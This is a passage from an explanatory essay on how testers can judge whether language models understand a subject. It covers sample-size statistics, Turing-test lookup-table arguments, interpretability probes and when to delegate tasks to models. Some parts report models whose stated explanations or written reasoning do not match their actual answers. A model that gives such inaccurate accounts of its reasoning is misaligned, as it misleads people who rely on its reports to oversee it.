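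Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. No school exam could be that long, but a model can easily answer 10,000 questions. If people mark the answers at $10 each, the test costs $100,000, and the tester has to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the model.

In 2024 they concluded that language models understood only very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries. Those models are now obsolete, but the method doesn't depend on the verdict.

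Very low failure rates matter in practice. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), OpenAI's o1 still failed about 0.1% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems after researchers had corrected errors in the answer key. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no failures should change a tester's mind. If the tester wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures in 520 trials shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

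### When the questions come in families

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions in a family are related on purpose. A model with the wrong idea about mass will probably get several questions in a family wrong, and one with the right idea will get them all right. The fifth question in a family therefore adds less information than a question on a new subject.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results on two questions from the same family. It is 0 if success on one says nothing about success on the other, and 1 if the model always gets whole families right or wrong. For n questions in families of size m, the effective number of independent questions is

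n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 200 families of five and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as 1,000/3, or about 333, independent questions. The next table shows how the conclusions change with ρ.

| ρ | Effective number of questions | A score of 0.9 supports a pass mark up to | No failures still allows a rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 500 | 0.864 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.855 | 0.9% |
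| 1 | 200 | 0.840 | 1.5% |

Survey statisticians make the same substitution. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide to a US health survey, explains how to use the effective sample size in the standard formula for the limits on a proportion. The effective sample size describes how precise an average is, so using it for a result with no failures is an approximation. When failures are rare, it sets the limit on the failure rate higher than necessary. Suppose all five results are the same in half of the families and independent in the other half. Then ρ is 0.5, and 200 families with no failures would limit the failure rate to about 0.5%, but the calculation with the effective sample size gives 0.9%.

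#### How large the correlation is in practice

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the uncertainty in models' scores on DROP, a reading test, was 3.05 times as large as it would have been with independent questions. With that much uncertainty, DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the uncertainty was only 10% larger than with independent questions.

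The correlation can be much higher when a program generates many questions from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) introduces a test on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, so each set of 45 gave barely more information than one independent question. The researchers concluded that the test could not separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

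*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 problems from the *GSM-Symbolic* templates. A small model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection to another when each of 100 templates supplied one problem, and by 9.2 points when each of ten templates supplied ten. The correlation within a template was 0.74, but it was only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project, so questions that share a source aren't always redundant.

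#### Why a perfect result hides the correlation

We can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures fall in the same families. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) addresses the same problem in health surveys. When nobody in a sample has a condition, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Analysts are then told to use the ordinary sample size and have an official review the result. For a test made of question families, that would mean counting all 1,000 questions as independent, which is the most optimistic choice.

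Common statistical software can make this worse. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars gives a width of zero when every answer is right, as if the model could never fail. The usual correction for related questions also gave error bars that were too narrow in small tests. In the paper's simulations, only a Bayesian method that let each group of questions have its own success rate was reliable at every test size. This method still has to assume how much the groups differ, and a perfect result can do little to correct that assumption if it is wrong.

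The tester therefore has to assume a value for ρ or take it from other models. Qiu tested the second option on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. He used results from ten earlier systems to predict the typical effect, across 119 others, of drawing tasks from fewer projects. His prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects. But ρ varied about tenfold between systems, so the prediction could be far off for any one of them. Models also differed in this way on CRTBench, where GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes hardly clustered within families but other models' mistakes did.

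A cautious tester can assume that ρ is 1 and count each family as one question. If 200 families then show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. This limit holds whatever the true correlation, as long as the families are an independent sample from the scope.

### Finding faults or measuring how common they are

Even if families count for less, whether to ask only independent questions depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose one pendulum question in 1,000 asks what changing the mass does. A test of 1,000 independent questions has a 37% chance of containing no such question, and a model whose only false belief is about mass would then get a perfect score. If the test contains one such question, the tester sees a single mistake and can't tell whether it was a slip or a false belief.

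Suppose the tester writes 200 families of five questions and includes one about mass in each. The believer gets all 200 mass questions wrong, and the pattern makes the false belief obvious. But the test also gives a failure rate of 20%, when the true rate in the scope is 0.1%. Families are good at finding faults that follow a pattern, but independent questions are better for estimating how often those faults matter.

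The tester can get some of both by drawing 200 starting questions at random from the scope and building a family around each. The score on the starting questions estimates the failure rate, and the other 800 questions help explain the failures. Or the tester could ask 600 independent questions, which would put an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate if all the answers were right, and use the remaining 400 for 80 families. Either way, the tester should report the two results separately.

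Smaller families also give more precise estimates. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 questions count as 667 independent ones when grouped in pairs, 333 in fives and 95 in twenties. A family should therefore be just large enough to distinguish the mistakes the tester is worried about. A keystone set would be ideal, but nobody has a list of the ways language models misunderstand a concept.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes another compromise. Its method learns which versions of a problem a model tends to fail, tests those more often, and then gives each failure less weight to correct for the extra testing. Measuring rare failures this way takes fewer questions, but the tester has to know how common each version is in the scope.

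### Explanations in place of questions

Teachers ask students to explain their answers partly because a good explanation shows how they would answer other questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham try to measure how many questions an explanation can replace.

They accept only an unambiguous procedure, such as a program, an equation or a particular table to look things up in. Suppose that a procedure covers a share p of the scope and would score s on those questions. The tester then samples only the remaining questions, and the lower limit on the model's average score becomes

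p·s + (1 − p)·L,

where L is the lower limit for the remaining questions.

In the paper's example, half of the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. The model correctly explains how it multiplies, so the tester needs to ask only about literature. If the model gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 literature questions, its rate of ridiculous answers is at most 0.3% on literature and at most 0.15% over the whole scope. Without the explanation, establishing the 0.15% limit would have taken 2,000 questions. For the average score, each literature question is worth four ordinary ones, because the explanation halves the uncertainty, which would normally take four times as many questions.

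This saving assumes that the model used the procedure it described and would use it reliably on every other question the procedure covers. If the procedure is a program, the tester can run it on thousands of questions. This shows that the program works, but not that the model follows it. A user who had the program also might not need the model.

Both assumptions can be false. In Lin and colleagues' training experiment, Llama 3.2 3B gave an answer that contradicted its own written reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, models were much better at writing a correct program than at carrying out the moves.

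#### Whether explanations predict other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested the two assumptions together. The researchers asked a model a question and had it explain its answer. Language models then wrote related questions, and people worked out which answers the explanation implied. The researchers compared these answers with the model's actual ones, leaving out questions that the explanation didn't settle.

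GPT-4, for example, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, predictions based on GPT-4's explanations matched its answers 81.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. Guessing would be right about half the time. Writing the reasoning first made no clear difference, although one might expect that reasoning to be closer to how the model reached its answer. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation sounded were almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (correlation of about 0.01).

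Some of the mismatches may come from the people who interpreted the explanations, because they agreed with each other only moderately. But even a much smaller mismatch would undo the savings. If GPT-4 explained half of a scope correctly, and its answers departed from the explanation on 16% of the questions covered, it would get 8% of the whole scope wrong, far above the 0.15% in the multiplication example. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's stricter standard would exclude the explanation about pork, since it isn't a precise procedure, but it would also exclude most of what models write when asked to explain themselves.

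*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested only predictions made with the explanation, so some of them might have been just as good without it. Newer research compares predictions with and without the explanation, and it is more encouraging. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models make predictions before and after seeing the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation improves a second model's predictions of the first model's answers to related questions. Explanations helped for every model tested. The paper also reports signs that models draw on information about themselves that an outside observer doesn't have.

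An explanation that improves predictions is useful evidence, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculation needs one that predicts every answer it covers. A tester can estimate how close an explanation comes to this by checking a random sample of the questions it covers. If 300 independent answers all match the explanation, the mismatch rate is probably below 1%. The tester can then use that figure instead of assuming there are no mismatches. The explanation saves fewer questions this way, but it still shows the tester where to look for a failure.

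### When real questions differ from the test

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's guarantee holds for a scope of any size and any mix of questions, but only if the tester draws the questions independently from that mix. A larger sample from the wrong mix only gives a more precise answer about that mix. Kaur therefore treats having enough questions and having representative ones as separate requirements.

Suppose again that one question in 1,000 is about changing the mass of the bob. A model that fails all of these questions and no others has a failure rate of 0.1%, and 1,000 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. A clockmaker who fits new bobs might ask about mass one time in ten, so the same model would fail 10% of the clockmaker's questions, even though the test result would still be correct for the questions it covered.

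A tester who knows roughly how the mix of questions in use differs from the mix in the test can adjust the limit. If no kind of question is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times as high, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. In the clockmaker's case, questions about mass are 100 times as common in use, so the limit becomes 30%, which is too high to be useful. If users ask a kind of question that the test could never have included, the test can't limit the failure rate in use.

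It is easy to leave out a kind of question by accident. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that question writers may skip things that seem too obvious to ask. They suspect that a model without this common sense would also fail harder questions, but they aren't sure. Published test questions cause a similar problem, because a limit based on questions in the model's training data doesn't apply to new ones.

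## Whether passing every question would prove understanding

A sample of questions always leaves some doubt about the questions nobody asked. Suppose a tester could somehow learn that a machine answers every question in the scope well. That would seem to prove the machine understands if understanding is an ability, but many philosophers think it wouldn't, because the machine might have produced the answers in the wrong way.

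### A machine that stores every reply

Much of this debate concerns the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass without being intelligent, meaning that it would have no thought or reason at all. A machine without thoughts presumably doesn't understand pendulums, so the argument matters for understanding too.

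People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block's imaginary programmers list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each time the judge answers, the machine repeats the search using all the sentences typed so far.

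During the hour, this machine could handle any what-if question and any question family, because its programmers have provided for them all. Yet Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but that isn't evidence that he is good at chess.

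Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He claims that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, rules out intelligence, but he doesn't claim that intelligence requires one particular kind. If we met Martians who made films and wrote for our scientific journals, he would count them as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. A tester who accepts Block's argument therefore can't fail a model just for working differently from a person.

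### Replies to Block

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to a flaw in its linguistic behavior, not to its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviorism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves. One possible flaw is that the machine's replies are fixed in advance, so it can't discuss this morning's news. Block considered this case and answered that a castaway on a desert island couldn't discuss the news either. Ben-Yami therefore has to identify a flaw that no intelligent person would share.

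Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table must also store the timing of every character, because Aunt Bertha, whom the table imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The judges also must not compare their conversations, because the same table governs all of them and a comparison might reveal it.

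McDermott then suggests how the table could be made. If scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, an automatic process could convert it into a table without anyone having to think up the replies. The table would be an optimized version of the program. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too, so we can't simply assume the table has none.

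Someone could use a program to calculate a pendulum's period for every length and strength of gravity, store the results in a table, and delete the program. The table would give the same answers, but defenders of model-based accounts could still deny that it understands pendulums, because nothing in it would use the relation between length and period.

### How fast the table grows

Block knew that his machine was too big to build. By one rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour-long test with 100 sentences allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But a tester is judging a real machine, so physical limits matter.

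Suppose a judge can choose from 1,000 questions at every turn of a conversation about pendulums. The right reply may depend on earlier turns (the judge might say "now double the length"), so a lookup table needs a reply for every possible sequence of questions, which means 1,000ⁿ replies for turn n. A program that works out its answers needs to store only its method and a record of the conversation, which grows by perhaps 200 characters a turn.

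| Turn | Replies the table needs | Characters in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 600 |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 2,000 |
| 40 | 10¹²⁰ | 8,000 |

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) cites a physics estimate that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits. By the fortieth turn, the table would fill the universe even if each reply took up only one bit.

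Shieber uses this growth to defend the Turing test. He compares the test to an *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that neither of two complicated diagrams of dots and lines is a redrawing of the other. Victoria secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks him which one she picked. Peter can work this out if his claim is true. Otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

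A Turing test likewise leaves a small, measurable chance of error. If a machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that it could handle less than half of all possible conversations is around 1 in 10²⁷. To handle half of them by lookup, a machine would need to store about half of the full table of conversations, which still wouldn't fit in the universe. So a machine that passes must be doing something other than looking up stored conversations.

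The test doesn't have to be long. Shieber starts from a generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on what the universe can store and assumes that each character of English carries about one bit of information. About 670 characters are then enough, or less than a minute of speech. If the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would still need only about 4,000 characters. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he reports a new calculation in which a memorizing machine could last only a few seconds.

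#### What the argument leaves open

Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence. A machine that doesn't store every reply has to compress them somehow, but compressing replies is not enough for understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" This one rule works in an enormous number of conversations, even though the program has no grasp of what a father is.

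A persistent judge would soon have caught Weizenbaum's program, so a compact machine that keeps passing is more impressive. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the response that a gigantic table would not be intelligent, but a compact program with exactly the same behavior would be. This response works only if no compact process could pass without intelligence. Block imagined a possible exception, a computer that predicts someone's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He suggested that the computer would only be calculating paths, even if its replies were good philosophy. According to Shieber, Block later said that a related claim about simulating a person went too far.

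The growth argument also depends on a free conversation. If each question stands alone and combines one of 100 lengths, one of 100 strengths of gravity and one of 100 masses, a table needs only a million answers and would fit on a phone. A tester who wants to rule out stored answers should hold longer conversations and ask follow-up questions that the developer couldn't have predicted. Shieber adds that a transcript proves little to anyone but the judge, because a reader can't tell whether the judge kept to topics prepared in advance. The tester also has to prevent outside help, because a six-line program could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

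### If only performance matters

Some people think that if a model passed every question, there would be nothing further to find out about whether it understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing considered the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and replaced it with a question about performance. Daniel Dennett has defended the Turing test as a strong enough test of thinking. Shieber explains the appeal of this view by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A child can fake a cold, because having a cold means having a germ. But it would be silly to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking fluency.

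In *Beyond Behavior*, Amir Konigsberg (2026) argues that correct outputs alone can't support claims that a system reasons or understands. With people, we have other evidence. When someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system like ours and learned the word "pain" as we did. Konigsberg wants AI research to make the change psychology made in the late 1950s, when it began to study mental processes again after decades of accepting only behavior as evidence.

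A tester can have a reason to look inside a model without choosing between these views. Fluency in Italian includes being able to say sentences that nobody has asked for yet, and a tester sees only a sample of answers. Knowing how a model produced its answers can help predict how it will answer other questions, which matters even to someone who cares only about performance.

### Signs of understanding inside a model

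When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this research to argue that models can have something like human understanding. They treat understanding as seeing connections and look for mechanisms that make connections at three levels.

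*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred whether the Golden Gate Bridge was presented in English, in another language or in a picture. When they amplified the pattern far beyond its normal strength, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

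*State-of-the-world understanding* connects facts about a situation and keeps them up to date. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained *probes*, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from the model's activations. The probes could identify what was on each of the 64 squares. The researchers then in effect asked a what-if question by altering the activations as if a disc had changed color. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

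*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Another small model learned to add the numbers 0 to 112, with the count starting again at 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 makes 13. It first memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it was nearly perfect on new sums as well. By then it had developed a mechanism that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, like moving the hand of a clock. Its score on the training sums was close to perfect from early on, so that score would not have revealed the change.

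#### Many mechanisms at once

Large models often keep their old methods when they learn a better one. Beckmann and Queloz describe the result as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that puts the total at roughly 92 and others that determine its last digits, and together they give 95. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are then good enough.

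The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found one that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but it can be outweighed by others that respond to how plausible the statements sound. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or on many shallow rules. Finding the principle inside the model doesn't settle this either, because another mechanism may determine the next answer.

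This seems a better reason to distrust a model than to deny that it understands anything. People also estimate a total before they work it out, and are swayed by whether a conclusion sounds true. Beckmann and Queloz accept this but say that people can notice their shortcuts and override them. A tester can check whether a model does the same by asking questions where the principle and the shortcut give different answers, such as whether an argument about absurd things is valid. In the pendulum example, the tester could ask about a world where gravity pulls every bob equally hard.

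### Whether a good navigator has a map

Giving directions is a good test case because researchers can compare the model's answers with a true map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. Without detours, the models gave a valid route for 96% to 99% of new trips. A probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

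Almost every turn the models suggested was legal, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would still make a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole onward routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the trips have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. A model that accepts an onward route in one case and rejects it in the other is treating the same place as two different places. If two routes lead to different places, some onward routes should be possible from only one of them, and the model should accept those routes only from that place.

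The researchers used three kinds of training data: shortest routes, shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks through the streets. They also tested the models by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones, as a detour would.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Recognized the same place | Found the differences between places | Valid routes with 10% detours |
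|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered distances | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It had streets in impossible directions and needed flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

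However, the test for recognizing the same place is strict. The model fails on a pair of routes to the same place if it gives even one onward route a reasonable probability after one of them but not after the other. The random-walk model failed half the time but still produced valid routes in 97% of trips when half of its turns were random detours, so a flawed map can be good enough for a particular task.

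Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. The two did about equally well on legal moves and under probes. But the championship version usually failed to recognize that two openings had led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. This version's choice of move depends on squares all over the board, which Beckmann and Queloz count in its favor. This may suggest that the model grasps how the squares depend on one another, but it doesn't show that the model has a single coherent representation of the board.

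Vafa and colleagues' new tests are consistency tests that need only the model's outputs, and they revealed a problem that the probes had missed. A tester could do the same with pendulums by shortening a 9 m string to 4 m in one conversation and lengthening a 1 m string to 4 m in another. The answers to all later questions should then match between the two conversations. Lin and colleagues' test, in which a model makes a change and undoes it, uses the same idea with a single starting point.

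The researchers also tried the method on eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All of these models are now old. The method also works only where the tester knows the possible states and the rules for moving between them.

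### Searching for truth inside a model

If a model has an internal representation of what is true, it should obey the rules of logic. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this idea to look for one without telling the search program which statements were true. As *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains, their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has three steps:

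1. Write pairs of opposite statements, such as "A heavier bob swings faster" and "A heavier bob does not swing faster".
2. Record the model's activations for both statements in each pair.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two statements, and that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe gives one of the statements a probability near 0. Without the second part, a probe could succeed by giving every statement a probability of 50%, like the forecaster who passes every negation check.

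| p⁺ | p⁻ | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss doesn't determine which answer means "true". A probe that reversed every answer would give 0.1 and 0.9 in the first row and have the same loss, so the researchers need another way to decide.

More seriously, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties besides truth satisfy the condition. Suppose a probe gives the positive statement 1 and the negative one 0 when a pair mentions a clock, and does the opposite for all other pairs. Its loss is exactly zero, although it has nothing to do with truth. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the pairs.

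The search's result therefore depends on which properties are prominent in the activations. Burns and colleagues found that the search often worked with very few pairs, sometimes just one, and took this as a sign that truth is prominent. But Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard method for finding the main direction of variation, which ignores logical consistency, made similar predictions. This suggests that the consistency condition contributed little to the search's predictions.

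The method looks for what distinguishes the two statements in a pair, but even an irrelevant word that appears in both can mislead it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that such a word can create another property that differs between the statements. If that property is prominent enough, the probe will learn it instead of truth.

Consistency doesn't prove understanding, whether it is in a model's answers or in its internal patterns. An internal pattern can obey logic without representing whether statements are true, so researchers need some statements they already know to be true or false.

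#### Signals of incoherence

A more recent study, *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), tested whether a model recognizes when a statement makes no sense. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical and linguistic examples, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (an open question that involves no contradiction). It chose the expected label for only 55.3% of them and labeled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical.

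Lee then trained probes to distinguish the coherent statements from all the others and tested them on new examples. The best probe's accuracy averaged 79% across the two groups. The model's own labels, reduced to the same two groups, averaged 67%. Probes that used only the words or the length of the statement did little better than chance. The activations therefore contained information about coherence that went beyond the wording and that the model's answers didn't fully reflect.

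The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood more than its answers showed. The probe had learned from labeled examples how to separate the cases, whereas the model had only an instruction and a strong tendency to answer "paradox". The result also comes from one small model, and Lee did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. The Othello-GPT experiments included that step, so they are better evidence that a model uses the information a probe can find.

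Internal evidence is most useful when it helps explain a failure that testers have already seen in the model's answers, as in Yoon and colleagues' study of negation.

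## What a passed test justifies handing over to a model

People can decide whether to rely on a model without settling whether it understands. The decision depends on the task as much as on the test, so the same score can justify letting a model do one task unsupervised and checking every step of its work on another.

### Working through the decision

Suppose a clock company has 500 designs and wants a model to order a new pendulum rod for each. The model has answered 1,000 independent questions about pendulums without a mistake.

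The company should first write down exactly what the model will do: read each design sheet, calculate the length of the rod and place an order with the factory. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. The description should therefore also state what the model may not do, such as change the supplier.

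Next, the company compares the 500 designs with the questions in the test. If the test covered only simple pendulums, with nearly all the mass in the bob, a perfect score is weak evidence that the model can handle designs with heavy rods. A heavy rod makes a pendulum swing faster than the formula predicts, so it has to be longer to keep time. The company should test the model on such designs or leave them out of the job.

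Then the company needs to know what an undetected mistake would cost. If a worker at the bench notices that a rod is the wrong length, the company loses one rod. If nobody notices until the clocks are in customers' homes, it may have to recall them. The average cost can be misleading because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) are benign but some are catastrophic. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend asking whether an action can be undone. The company can delete a draft order, and the factory can shorten a rod that is too long, but it has to scrap one that is too short.

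The fourth step is to ask whether anyone can check the results. A worker can hang a finished pendulum and time 100 swings in a few minutes without knowing how the model calculated the length. If the model were advising on which designs will still sell in ten years, no such check would exist.

Only then can the company decide how closely to supervise the model. The table gives reasonable starting points.

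| Are the cases like those tested? | Can someone check the results cheaply? | Cost of an undetected error | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes, and reliably | Low or high | The model works alone, and nothing takes effect until it passes the check |
| Yes | No | Low | The model works alone, and a person examines a sample |
| Yes | No | High | A person approves every step that can't be undone |
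| No | No | Low | A small trial, to build up a record |
| No | No | High | A person decides, and the model at most advises |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately.

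### Small error rates and long tasks

As the section on sample sizes explained, 1,000 correct answers still allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%. That sounds low, but the model has to get 500 rods right. If the rate really is 0.3% and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole order is correct is

0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The true failure rate may be much lower. At 0.03% per rod, the model would have an 86% chance of completing the order without a mistake. But the test can't distinguish these cases, so a company that can't tolerate any mistakes should plan for a 22% chance. A 95% chance would require a failure rate of about 0.01% per rod, and showing that would take around 29,000 independent questions with no failures.

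Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the model misreads one kind of design sheet, all its mistakes will be in orders that include that kind. In the most extreme case, every rod is wrong in 0.3% of orders and the other orders have no mistakes. Mistakes can also become more common as a task goes on, as they did for some models in the adding experiments described earlier. The 22% depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent, so a company that plans to use a model for long tasks should test it on long tasks.

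#### Checking each step

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula for work that a person checks. If the model does every step, and the person redoes any step in which they find a mistake, the chance that a step ends up right is

p = a + (1 − a) · c · w.

Here *a* is the chance that the model gets the step right, *c* is the chance that the person notices a mistake, and *w* is the chance that the person then does the step correctly. The formula assumes that the person never rejects correct work. With *a* = 0.997 and *w* = 0.99, checking has this effect on the 500 rods:

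| Share of mistakes the person notices | Chance that all 500 rods are right |
|---|---|
| 0% (no checking) | 22% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 97% |

A careless check helps only a little. Checking is also tedious when the model is good, because the checker would have only one or two mistakes to find in 500 rods. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that people check AI output less thoroughly under time pressure or when the work is complex, which is often when mistakes are most likely.

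If a mistake is easy to detect but hard to locate, the company can check the work in blocks and repeat any block that fails. Repeating the entire order until it came out right would take about 2,250 calculations on average. Checking after every 50 rods would reduce that to about 580, because a mistake would require repeating only one block.

Another method is to calculate each length three times and take the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, this raises the chance of an order with no mistakes from 22% to 99%. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi took a vote at every move for the same reason. But voting and repetition only remove slips. The believer would give the same wrong length for a heavier bob every time, so the majority answer would also be wrong.

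#### Who bears the cost of checking

The person who decides how carefully to check may not be the one harmed by mistakes. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. A worker who noticed at least 38% of the AI system's mistakes and redid those tasks would succeed more often than by working alone.

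But checking takes effort. Using the paper's figures, suppose the worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose also that doing the task by hand takes the worker 4 points of effort, of which the employer bears 30%, and that the AI system is free to use.

| | Success rate | Worker's average gain | Employer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
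| By hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI system, no checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A worker who is bad at spotting mistakes gains too little from checking to make it worthwhile, so using the AI system without checking it is best for the worker but worse for the employer. This happens even though the worker in this example isn't lazy and doesn't overestimate the AI system. In the theoretical model, a small difference in how well workers spot mistakes can also be enough to switch them from careful checking to none. An employer who approves an AI system on the condition that staff check its work should therefore find out whether they do.

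### How reliable agents have been

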